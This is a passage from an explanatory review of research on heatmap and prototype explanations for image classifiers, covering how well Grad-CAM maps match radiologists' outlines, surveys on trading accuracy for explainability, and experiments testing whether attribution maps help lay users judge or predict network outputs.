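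Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. According to the July 2022 revision of the preprint, its average overlap was still 26.6 percent worse than the radiologists' (95 percent confidence interval 18.1 to 35.0 percent), and its hit rate was 29.4 percent worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76 percent worse. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains some of this. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM matched the reference outlines 56 percent better than the second group of radiologists did. These figures cover only films in which the network had correctly found the disease.

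Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, an account of the study, concludes that heatmaps may not be ready for clinical use. That is reasonable if doctors are supposed to use the maps to locate disease. It doesn't follow that the maps misdescribe the network, because overlap with a clinician's drawing measures plausibility. Saporta and colleagues say that either the network or the attribution method could cause poor overlap.

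Their result for medical devices illustrates the problem. Given one film with a device and one without, the network would score the film with the device higher about 97 percent of the time. Yet the heatmaps overlapped the drawn devices with a score of only 0.16, and the hottest point fell inside the drawing in 36 percent of cases. Grad-CAM may have missed what the network used. Or the network may have recognised a device from a short piece of wire, or from something else that tends to appear in films of patients with devices, in which case a faithful map would overlap poorly with the drawing. One way to find out would be to cover the outlined device and see whether the output changed.

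Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's maps matched the drawings better when the network was more confident. A poorly placed map could therefore be a rough warning about a prediction, but the confidence score is available without a map, and the study did not examine whether the map gives any information beyond that score.

Newer medical papers still often rely on plausibility. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 study of a chest X-ray classifier, asked clinicians to review 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps. They rated the maps 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility on average, and noticed that image artefacts had influenced 9 percent of them. The network had classified all 100 films correctly, so the ratings cannot show whether the maps look less convincing when it is wrong. The review also did not test whether the network used the highlighted areas. The paper does warn readers to treat the heatmaps as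 coarse localisation.

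## Surveys of how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation

People might want an explanation even if it describes the network poorly, and might accept more mistakes to get one. Several surveys have tried to measure how many more mistakes people would accept. The most direct approach is to ask people how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations.

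In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked 950 people, 50 in each of 19 studies of image classifiers, how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. The participants were crowd workers in the United States, and most knew little about machine learning. Before answering, they spent about 7 to 14 minutes trying to use real explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

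### What the HIVE participants could do with an explanation

Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation for classifiers that identified either birds, from 200 species, or everyday objects. Grad-CAM heatmaps were post-hoc, and the other three kinds came from models designed to be interpretable. BagNet scores many small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows how much each patch contributed to the prediction. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph to prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs, and shows the user up to ten of these pairs. ProtoTree makes similar comparisons one after another in a decision tree. The full tree has 511 decision points and was too much for people in early trials, so participants only had to make the last two decisions.

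In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph, one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues left out the names of the species and objects so that participants would have to rely on the explanation. Each participant judged ten predictions, five of them wrong. The table gives the percentage of predictions that participants accepted, from the *Supplementary material for "HIVE"*.

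| Explanation and images | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| Grad-CAM, objects | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0 | 64.4 |

A useful explanation would lead people to accept most correct predictions and few wrong ones. With Grad-CAM on bird images, the two acceptance rates differ by only 5 percentage points. Three example photographs of the predicted species helped somewhat, raising acceptance of correct predictions to 83.2 percent and lowering acceptance of wrong ones to 63.2 percent. With ProtoPNet, participants judged about 60 percent of predictions correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

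Kim and colleagues interpret these results as confirmation bias, because people tended to believe a prediction once they had an explanation for it. The study can't show that the explanations caused this belief, because no group judged the same predictions without them. The bird classifier behind the Grad-CAM maps is normally wrong 19 percent of the time, but it was wrong in half of the cases participants saw. Participants who assumed the classifier was fairly accurate would have accepted most of its predictions with or without a map. The table does show that participants could barely tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

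One likely reason is that the heatmaps for right and wrong predictions look alike. On the bird photographs, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the bird for 92 percent of correct predictions and 83 percent of wrong ones. A heatmap that covers the bird looks sensible whichever species the network predicts. BagNet's results suggest that a faithful heatmap isn't enough to make people reject wrong predictions. Its heatmap comes directly from the calculation that produces the prediction, but participants still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.

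In the distinction task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so they could not simply agree with a single answer. Guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues give 40 percent as an example of participants' accuracy. Participants were correct 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree.

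The results also depended on how the researchers presented the choices. In an earlier version of the study, participants who saw four Grad-CAM maps of an everyday object chose correctly 27.8 percent of the time without the names of the predicted objects and 45.4 percent with them. For BagNet, accuracy was 42.0 percent without the names and 32.0 percent with them. Doctors normally see the name of the predicted disease, so the versions without names may understate how much a map helps someone who knows what to look for.

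### The price they named

After participants learned their scores, their average rating of how well they understood the model fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. One participant had expected to do well and was surprised to score little better than chance. Finally, Kim and colleagues asked participants to imagine a baseline model that gives no explanations, and to state the minimum accuracy that would convince them to use it over the model they had just worked with. Participants answered for a low-risk use (identifying birds for science or education), a medium-risk use (automatic grocery checkout) and a high-risk use (interpreting the scene around a self-driving car).

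On average, participants would switch to a model without explanations if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in the low-risk case, 8.2 points in the medium-risk case and 10.9 points in the high-risk case. For example, participants in one Grad-CAM study wanted an extra 5.6 points over the classifier's 81.0 percent accuracy, so they would have switched at 86.6 percent.

In the high-risk case, the average participant would keep the explained model unless the alternative removed nearly half of its mistakes. Averaged over the 19 studies, the explained models were wrong about 24 percent of the time, and an extra 10.9 points of accuracy would reduce that to about 13 percent.

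An overall average of heatmaps and prototypes says little about heatmaps. The seven Grad-CAM studies alone average 5.2, 7.5 and 10.3 points, slightly less than the overall figures. But grouping the studies by model as well as by explanation shows a pattern that has little to do with the type of explanation:

| Explanation and images | Model's accuracy (%) | Extra points, low risk | Extra points, medium risk | Extra points, high risk | Accuracy required at high risk (%) |
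|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 81.7 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 88.7 |
| Grad-CAM, birds | 81.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 88.8 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 79.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 89.5 |
| Grad-CAM, objects | 76.1 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 88.3 |
| BagNet, birds | 74.2 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 84.7 |
| BagNet, objects | 66.7 | 9.7 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 82.4 |

The margin tended to be larger when the explained model was less accurate. In the top four rows, the margin for high-risk use ranges from 7.0 to 12.2 points, but the required accuracy is always between 88 and 90 percent. Many participants may have had a target in mind, such as "about 90 percent for a self-driving car", and typed it in. The margin would then mostly measure how far the explained model fell short of that target. For Grad-CAM, the margin was 7.8 points with the better classifier and 12.2 with the worse one, and it is hard to see why a heatmap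 should be worth more because it comes with a worse model. The images also differed between these studies, so model accuracy may not be the only reason the margins differed.

The same mechanism could explain why the margin grows with risk. Several participants wrote that they need more accuracy when more is at stake, which applies whether or not a model is explained. But the question fixed the accuracy of the explained model, so they could express this need only by asking for higher accuracy from the unexplained one. Other participants were clearly concerned about the missing explanation. One wanted higher accuracy from an unexplained model at high stakes because there would be "no way for me to question or check its progress".

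The question's wording and placement probably raised the figures too. Asking what would "convince" someone to switch implies that switching needs a reason, and the question came at the end of a session devoted to explanations. A neutral version might offer pairs of models with different accuracies and let people choose. The choice was also hypothetical, so participants didn't have to ride in the car or lose money when the model they chose was wrong.

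Individual answers varied widely, so the average of 10.9 points does not describe a typical person very well. The standard deviation was 7.7 points in the low-risk case and 9.7 in the high-risk case, about as large as the margins. Some participants would have switched for a gain of one percent, and said they didn't need to know how the model worked.

Even so, it is striking that people asked for any margin right after learning how little the explanations had helped them. Perhaps they valued explanations for other reasons, such as a sense of control, or expected to get better at using them.

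### Whether the margin could pay for itself

An explanation could justify a loss of accuracy if it helped people catch enough of the model's mistakes. How many is enough takes only a little algebra. Suppose that the explained model is right with probability p. Its user wrongly rejects a share w of its correct outputs and catches a share c of its wrong ones. Suppose also that the user repairs every error they catch, and ends up with a wrong answer whenever they reject a correct output. The user and the model together are then right with probability

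p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

The HIVE participants who judged birds with Grad-CAM rejected 27.6 percent of the correct predictions and caught 32.8 percent of the wrong ones. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, this gives

0.80 × 0.724 + 0.20 × 0.328 ≈ 0.64

Someone who accepted every output without looking at a heatmap would be right 80 percent of the time. Following the participants' judgements would lower this to 64 percent, because when a model is usually right, people have far more chances to reject a correct output by mistake than to catch a wrong one.

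Checking the outputs improves on blind acceptance only if

(1 − p)c > pw

At p = 0.80, users improve on the model's accuracy only if they reject wrong outputs at more than four times the rate at which they reject correct ones. In this Grad-CAM study the ratio was about 1.2, which is enough only if the model is right less than about 54 percent of the time. For all eight Grad-CAM and BagNet versions of the agreement task, the same formula gives a figure below the model's accuracy. The gap is smallest for BagNet on birds with example photographs, where the formula gives 73.5 percent and the model's accuracy is 74.2 percent.

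An explanation would have to do even better to be worth the margins that participants named. The next table shows what share of wrong outputs the user of an explained model that is right 80 percent of the time must catch to match the accuracy of an unexplained model. The unexplained model is more accurate by the stated margin, and its user accepts every output.

| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | Margin of 6.2 points | Margin of 8.2 points | Margin of 10.9 points |
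|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 41% | 55% |
| 5% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
| 10% | 71% | 81% | 95% |

A radiologist who rejected one correct output in ten would therefore need to catch almost every mistake to make up for a 10.9-point loss in accuracy.

This calculation is only an illustration, and some of its assumptions are harsh. Most of the crowd workers were presumably not bird experts, while a radiologist knows about lungs and can catch errors without a map. The formula also counts doubting a correct output as a mistake, though a radiologist may look again and accept it. The rates could also change if wrong outputs were as rare as they normally are. However, the assumption that users repair every error they notice is generous. A proper test requires a controlled experiment that measures what people decide with and without the explanation. An explanation may also have value that the formula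 leaves out, such as helping an auditor find a shortcut that affects thousands of patients.

### A direct choice between accuracy and explanation

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, seemed to find the opposite. They ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They told participants that an explainable AI is one whose decisions can be known and understood in non-technical terms, but didn't show them any actual explanations.

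Participants valued explainability when they rated it by itself. In the first study, 170 people read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for each to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made decisions and AI that only made recommendations. Samples chosen to match the US and UK populations gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 across all uses, again with higher ratings when more was at stake.

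Nussberger and colleagues then varied the stakes for five uses: allocating vaccines, prioritising hurricane victims, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and assigning standby seats on flights. They also varied whether the thing being allocated was scarce. High stakes and scarcity each made explainability more important to people. In a further study, 261 people rated explainability for models with accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but averaged at least 3.72 at every level.

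These ratings compared a system that gave an explanation with the same system without one, so participants could call an explanation important without giving anything up. Two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, therefore asked participants to trade accuracy against explainability. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions under which people in the earlier studies had valued an explanation most.

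Participants leaned modestly toward accuracy, with averages of −0.36 and −0.32 on a scale where 0 means indifference. The reported test statistics imply that each average is about a quarter of a standard deviation from 0, so many participants must have chosen the explainable side. In the larger study, each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and Nussberger and colleagues describe the effects of both as extremely small.

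The ends of the slider also make the result hard to apply. A vaccine system with no accuracy would be useless even if it could be fully explained, so a reasonable person would avoid that end even if they cared a great deal about explanations. Their position on the slider doesn't show whether they would give up 5 or 10 points of accuracy for an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more valuable.

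The results of HIVE and the slider studies can both hold for the same person. Imagine someone who wants 90 percent accuracy from a high-risk system and is content with 84 percent from a low-risk one. Kim and colleagues offer this person an explained model with 80 percent accuracy. The person asks for 4 more points at low risk and 10 at high risk, and so seems to value explanations more when the stakes are higher. On Nussberger's slider, the same person moves towards accuracy as the stakes rise, and so seems to value explanations less, even though their view of explanations hasn't changed. In both sets of studies, people want more accuracy when more is at stake.

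Nussberger and colleagues are uneasy about their own result. They borrow the term "intellectual debt" from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who uses it for answers people have without knowing why they work. A drug whose mechanism is unknown can interact dangerously with another drug, and several opaque AI systems in one hospital might also interact in unexpected ways. Participants were most willing to accept answers they didn't understand when the stakes were high, which is also when an unexpected failure would do the most damage. The worry is reasonable, but it is about what people should prefer, and it assumes that an explanation would reveal such failures in advance.

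People still seem to prefer accuracy in medicine after longer reflection. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues organised two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each had 18 members, who spent five days on the subject and then voted on systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in the two health care scenarios, but gave explanations at least equal weight in the scenarios outside health care. With only 36 jurors, the votes can't be used to estimate the views of the population.

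### Surveys about health care

The largest weight on explanations comes from conjoint surveys, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 Danish adults to imagine that a hospital would use AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. Each person made 12 choices, picking one of three AI systems or none of them. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each attribute mattered:

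| Attribute | Share of total importance |
|---|---|
| Whether the physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well the decision can be explained | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| Performance compared with a physician | 6.6% |
| Diagnosis or treatment planning | 3.0% |
| Severity of the diseases it is used for | 1.5% |

Explanation counted for about four times as much as performance. But a conjoint survey measures an attribute's importance by the gap between its best and worst levels, so the result depends on which levels the researchers include. In this survey, the AI's performance ranged from as good as a physician's to "significantly better", while the worst explanation was none at all. Ploug and colleagues say that including systems that perform worse than physicians would probably have given performance more weight.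 They left those systems out because they don't expect hospitals to introduce them.

The scores for the separate levels, called part-worth utilities, are more informative about heatmaps than the overall percentages are. A higher score means that people liked a level more.

| Attribute | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision | 1.11 |
| | Less explainable than a physician's decision | −0.27 |
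| | No explanation | −0.84 |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician | 0.27 |
| | Somewhat better | 0.05 |
| | Equally good | −0.32 |

Adding the scores gives a total for each system. A system that performs like a physician and explains itself like one scores 1.11 − 0.32 = 0.79, while an unexplained system that performs significantly better scores −0.84 + 0.27 = −0.57. But a network with a heatmap hardly explains its decision as well as a physician who can answer questions. If it belongs in the middle category and performs like a physician, it scores −0.27 − 0.32 = −0.59, almost the same as the better but unexplained system. On these averages, the Danish public would be about indifferent between a partial explanation and a significant gain in performance. The survey gave no figure for "significantly", so it is unknown how large a gain respondents had in mind.

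Toh, Chan and colleagues adapted the Danish survey for Singapore in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025). Among 596 respondents, responsibility accounted for 31.5 percent of the total importance, explainability for 27.7 percent, discrimination testing for 15.9 percent and the quality of the AI's suggestions for about 9 percent. The preference for explanations therefore appeared in two quite different countries. But the Singapore survey also included only systems at least as good as a doctor, which was the main weakness of the Danish one. Its respondents came from a panel that regularly answers questions about health and ethics, and Toh and colleagues think they may be more interested in the subject than other people.

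Toh and colleagues also report a survey by Felix Busch and colleagues of more than 13,800 hospital patients in 43 countries. About 70 percent preferred an explainable AI even if it was less accurate than a black box. The sample is large and varied, and patients had to weigh explainability against accuracy. But the result doesn't show how much accuracy they would give up, which could be one percentage point or ten.

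Toh and colleagues contrast their result with Nussberger's, which they describe as US research, and elsewhere they emphasise cultural differences. The range of AI performance offered to participants seems to explain the contrast better, and an American survey supports this. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI diagnoses a rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices between two visits, with the AI's performance ranging from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist.

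With this wider range, performance had the largest effect. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI was better than a specialist than when it was worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points, training data that represented the US population added 11.9, and approval by the Food and Drug Administration added 11.1. Ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed nearly the same pattern.

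The result changes for systems at least as good as a general practitioner, which is roughly the range in the Danish survey. An AI at that level already adds 19.1 of the 32.5 points, so improving it to better than a specialist adds only 13.4, less than the presence of a clinician does. Americans, like Danes and Singaporeans, seem to care more about having a doctor involved than about improving an AI that is already as good as a general practitioner. The comparison is rough because having a doctor present differs from having a doctor responsible.

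The survey by Bracic and colleagues did not test whether people would give up accuracy for an explanation, because explainability was not among its six attributes. The closest attribute was information about the training data, which describes how developers built the model but doesn't explain any particular diagnosis. So the importance of performance in this survey is not evidence that people care little about explanations.

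### Why the answers differ

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers offered people.

| Survey | Explanation on offer | Accuracy on offer | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Real heatmaps or prototypes | Explained model right 67 to 82 percent of the time | Explained model, unless the other is 6 to 11 points better |
| Nussberger and colleagues | A decision that people can understand | From "completely accurate" to "not at all accurate" | Accuracy, by a modest amount |
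| Ploug and colleagues; Toh and colleagues | Up to the standard of a doctor's explanation | Never worse than a doctor | Explanation |
| Bracic and colleagues | None | From worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist | Accuracy |

People care most about accuracy when they could end up with a bad system, and much less when every option is at least as good as a doctor. This is sensible, and it means that no survey can find one fixed amount of accuracy that people would give up for an explanation. The Danish and Singaporean results could give some guidance to a hospital choosing between two pneumonia networks that both match its radiologists, but they would not apply if one of the networks were clearly worse than the radiologists.

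Preferences also depend on who answers. Ploug and colleagues cite a study in which industry experts chose a system to support aircraft turbine maintenance. They gave performance a weight of 0.61 and explainability 0.20, roughly the reverse of the Danish public's priorities. The experts may have felt able to judge a turbine without an explanation, or may have had a clearer idea of the consequences of a failure. Patients usually have to rely on the doctor to judge the output, which may be why respondents in both conjoint surveys ranked the doctor's responsibility above everything else. Patients may also be satisfied if the doctor understands the system, even if they do not.

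Only Kim and colleagues showed people actual attribution maps. In the other surveys that offered an explanation, participants had to imagine one. The descriptions encouraged them to imagine a good one, which they could understand or which was as informative as a doctor's. Many people would give up some accuracy for such an explanation. A hospital can't use their answers to justify choosing a less accurate network that comes with a Grad-CAM map, because the map may be unfaithful and often looks just as sensible when the network is wrong.

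## Experiments with lay users

Many people would give up some accuracy for a helpful explanation, so it matters whether attributions help. Most experiments on this use crowd workers, who earn small sums for judging photographs or short texts online. They can't stand in for radiologists, but researchers can recruit hundreds of them and compare several kinds of explanation at once. A few experiments instead recruited people trained in machine learning, but gave them tasks that need no special knowledge, such as spotting a bus. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2023 and used much weaker networks than current ones.

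### The placebo control

In the simplest design, one group sees a network's predictions and another sees the same predictions with heatmaps. If the second group does better, the reason may be the information in the maps, but it may also be that people had something colourful to look at, spent longer on each image, or were reassured that the system offered any explanation at all. Medical researchers address the same problem by giving the comparison group a placebo, and the equivalent for attributions is a set of random scores.

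*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a large experiment with human subjects, which found that feature attributions were only marginally useful to people making decisions, and in some cases led to worse ones. The experiment included a placebo explanation, which helps show how much of any gain comes from the information in the attributions. For example, if people picking the better of two models were right 60 percent of the time with real attributions and 55 percent with random scores, the information in the real scores would account for only half of the 10-point gain over guessing.

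*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) cites Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, in which highlighted words made people trust the machine's predictions more even when the highlighting was random. A rise in trust after a hospital adds heatmaps to its network is therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned anything from them. Few experiments include a placebo group that sees random explanations, and several have no comparison group at all.

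### Judging whether a prediction is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen gave 320 lay participants a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. About half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, which mostly show familiar things, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone first saw a definition of the label and three typical examples.

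For each set of photographs, one group got no further help. Two others saw attribution maps, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the label's score as high as possible. Another group saw the three training photographs with that label that were most similar, by the network's measure, to the photograph being judged. The last group saw a kind of placebo, a heatmap from a separate network that highlights whatever object stands out and has no connection with the classifier. Such a heatmap looks more sensible than random scores.

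The table shows how often people accepted the label of an unaltered photograph. The network was wrong about half of these photographs.

| Help besides the confidence score | ImageNet, correct labels accepted (%) | ImageNet, wrong labels accepted (%) | Dogs, correct labels accepted (%) | Dogs, wrong labels accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 39.2 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
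| Extremal perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| Unrelated heatmap | 83.8 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 53.8 |
| Three similar photographs | 89.3 | 36.7 | 79.6 | 67.0 |

Both attribution methods made people accept more labels, including wrong ones. With Grad-CAM, overall acceptance rose from 62.3 to 64.3 percent on ImageNet and from 66.7 to 69.1 percent on dog images. Extremal perturbation raised it to 73.3 percent on dog images, and most of that increase came from wrong labels. The maps often highlighted a large part of the dog's body, which looks reasonable for any breed.

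Only similar photographs led people to accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones, and only on ImageNet. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. But three photographs of the wrong breed of dog may look almost exactly like the right breed to someone who doesn't know dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also included photographs with tiny alterations designed to fool the network. Over all the ImageNet photographs, people shown similar photographs judged 76.1 percent of labels correctly, compared with 72.6 percent for Grad-CAM, 72.1 percent for the unrelated heatmap and 72.4 percent for the confidence score alone. Accuracy was significantly higher with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM or the unrelated heatmap. On dogs, similar photographs reduced accuracy from 61.7 to 57.2 percent, and extremal perturbation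 reduced it to 56.7 percent. Eleven machine learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six shown similar photographs averaged 76.7 percent and the five shown Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 percent, but these groups are too small to prove much.

Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with how well each map overlapped a box around the object. The correlation was at most 0.22, and it was close to zero for three of the four combinations of method and dataset. A method that does well on such benchmarks may be no more useful to the person looking at the map.

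### Accepting more advice, right or wrong

A classifier is normally wrong much less than half the time, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurately people would judge its labels on the usual mix of photographs. Their baseline, a rule that accepts any ImageNet label with a confidence of at least 0.55, judges 80.8 percent of labels correctly. People shown the confidence score would reach 84.8 percent, and people shown the best kind of heatmap would reach 88.8 percent.

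Heatmaps look much better by these estimates, but all three kinds, including the unrelated one, beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points. Roughly half of the gain over the confidence score alone therefore didn't require a map of the classifier. Much of the gain probably came from easy photographs that the network labelled correctly with high confidence. People accepted 98.0 percent of these labels with Grad-CAM and 92.2 percent without a map, and easy photographs make up about three quarters of the usual mix.

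Some simple algebra shows how a map without any information could improve decisions. Suppose that the network is right with probability p, and that the map persuades people to accept an extra share d of its predictions, right and wrong alike. Each additional correct prediction they accept is a gain and each additional wrong one is a loss:

change in accuracy = pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d

Suppose an explanation makes users accept a network's answers 5 percentage points more often, whether those answers are right or wrong. In a task with two possible answers, the users' accuracy doesn't change if the network is right half the time. It rises by 3 points if the network is right 80 percent of the time, and by 4.5 points if it is right 95 percent of the time. A test with an accurate network can therefore make an uninformative explanation look useful. Telling users to trust the computer more would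 have the same effect.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) list eight earlier experiments in which explanations improved people's performance. In every one, the AI would have done better without the people. In a test with deceptive hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 percent, and the two together 74.6 percent.

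The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that always agreeing with it would not be the best strategy. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For the logic questions, the explanation was a written argument, so only the review tasks tested attributions.

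On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not improve results significantly more than a confidence score did. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the net change was minimal.

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce this over-reliance by also highlighting the words that counted against the AI's answer. One beer review, for example, began with praise and ended with criticism, and someone who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading too soon. In a pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting both sides made people somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice, but they did better overall when only the words in favour were highlighted. Highlighting both sides when the AI was unsure, and one side otherwise, didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

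### Maps of the wrong network

If people use an attribution map to decide whether to follow a network, a nonsensical map should make them less likely to follow it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups could see a network's guess before making their own, and three of those groups also saw an attribution map.

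The first kind of map came from applying integrated gradients to the network that had made the guess. The second came from a faulty network that Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age, and these maps often highlighted the background. The third was a random patch near the edge of the photograph. The guess always came from the good network, so any difference between these groups had to come from the maps.

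| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and the right network's map | 8.0 |
| Guess and the faulty network's map | 8.5 |
| Guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from a cartoon character called Pat | 8.0 |

The network on its own had an average error of 8.5 years. Its guesses improved people's accuracy, but adding any of the three maps made no significant difference. The three map groups ranked in the order one would expect if good maps helped slightly. However, presenting the network as a teammate named Pat, which reveals nothing about how it works, did as well as the best map.

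Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's answers were to the network's prediction, which is closer to what other researchers call reliance. None of the maps changed it significantly, but the experiment can't rule out moderate effects. The results are compatible with a random map moving people's answers up to about a year and a half further from the network's, which would be a sizeable change.

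Participants also rated how reasonable the explanations seemed. The right network's maps got 5.4 out of 7, the faulty network's 5.1, and the random ones 4.7. One person who saw random maps noticed that the network seemed bad at finding the face, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Trusting the network worked out because its guesses were good. But the participants didn't know that the maps were fake, and a network that judges age by the background could go badly wrong on the next photograph. Someone who ignores a map like this would also ignore a faithful map that reveals a shortcut.

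### Predicting what the network will do

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its output, including its mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict a network's output for 14 photographs. For half of the photographs, they had to say whether the network would report a cat, and for the other half, a horse. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples and what the network had reported for them. Half of the participants also saw maps for these examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about, because it could have given away the answer.

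People with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for people without them. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. Both groups scored below the 71 percent that anyone would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

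Participants did badly mainly because they expected the network to be right. They predicted a correct output in 67.3 percent of cases, but the network was correct in only 42.9 percent. Across all groups, participants were right about 79.4 percent of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal. They did worse on its mistakes, which users most need to anticipate. They were right about 46.9 percent of the photographs in which it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7 percent of those in which it missed one.

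The maps changed what people noticed. When people were asked what the network was sensitive to, features that a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, made up 83.9 percent of answers from those with maps and 54.6 percent from those without. People without maps more often mentioned things like the background and image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may lead people to neglect properties of the whole image, such as brightness.

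Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, found a hint of the same problem. They asked people with machine learning experience whether blurring part of a photograph would change the answer of a network that detects buses and trains. People without maps were right 56.9 percent of the time. The groups with maps scored between 54.2 and 68.1 percent, and none of the differences was significant. Of the people without maps, 83 percent described a simple pattern, that blurring didn't change the answer when the network had detected no bus or train in the original photograph. Only 12.5 percent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps described it. Each group had only about six members, so the 83 percent is probably five people.

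Attributions worked better in an artificial task from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers had 15 practice questions to learn when making a piece of furniture longer would raise its price, which varied from item to item. They were told to ignore anything they knew about real furniture. Some saw only the measurements, while others also saw importance scores from LIME, SHAP or a third method. According to Im and colleagues, LIME brought a significant improvement.

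The task suits LIME unusually well. LIME's weight for length approximates the slope of the price near the item, and the sign of that slope answers the question. A SHAP score need not reveal that sign, as the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows. People could learn to read the score with two measurements and one precise question, whereas a heatmap of a chest X-ray has thousands of scores and no such question.

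### Choosing the better of two models

A hospital choosing between two pneumonia networks could compare their maps as well as their test results. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with 54 crowd workers. They showed the workers maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation.

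The experiment had no group without maps, but this matters less than usual because the two networks' predictions were identical, so people without maps would have had no reason to prefer either. The larger problem is that guided backpropagation did almost as well as Guided Grad-CAM. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers, so the workers can't have learned much from them about what either network had learned. Perhaps VGG-16 produces nicer maps. The experiment compared only one pair of networks, so it is unclear whether people recognised the better network or chose the nicer maps.

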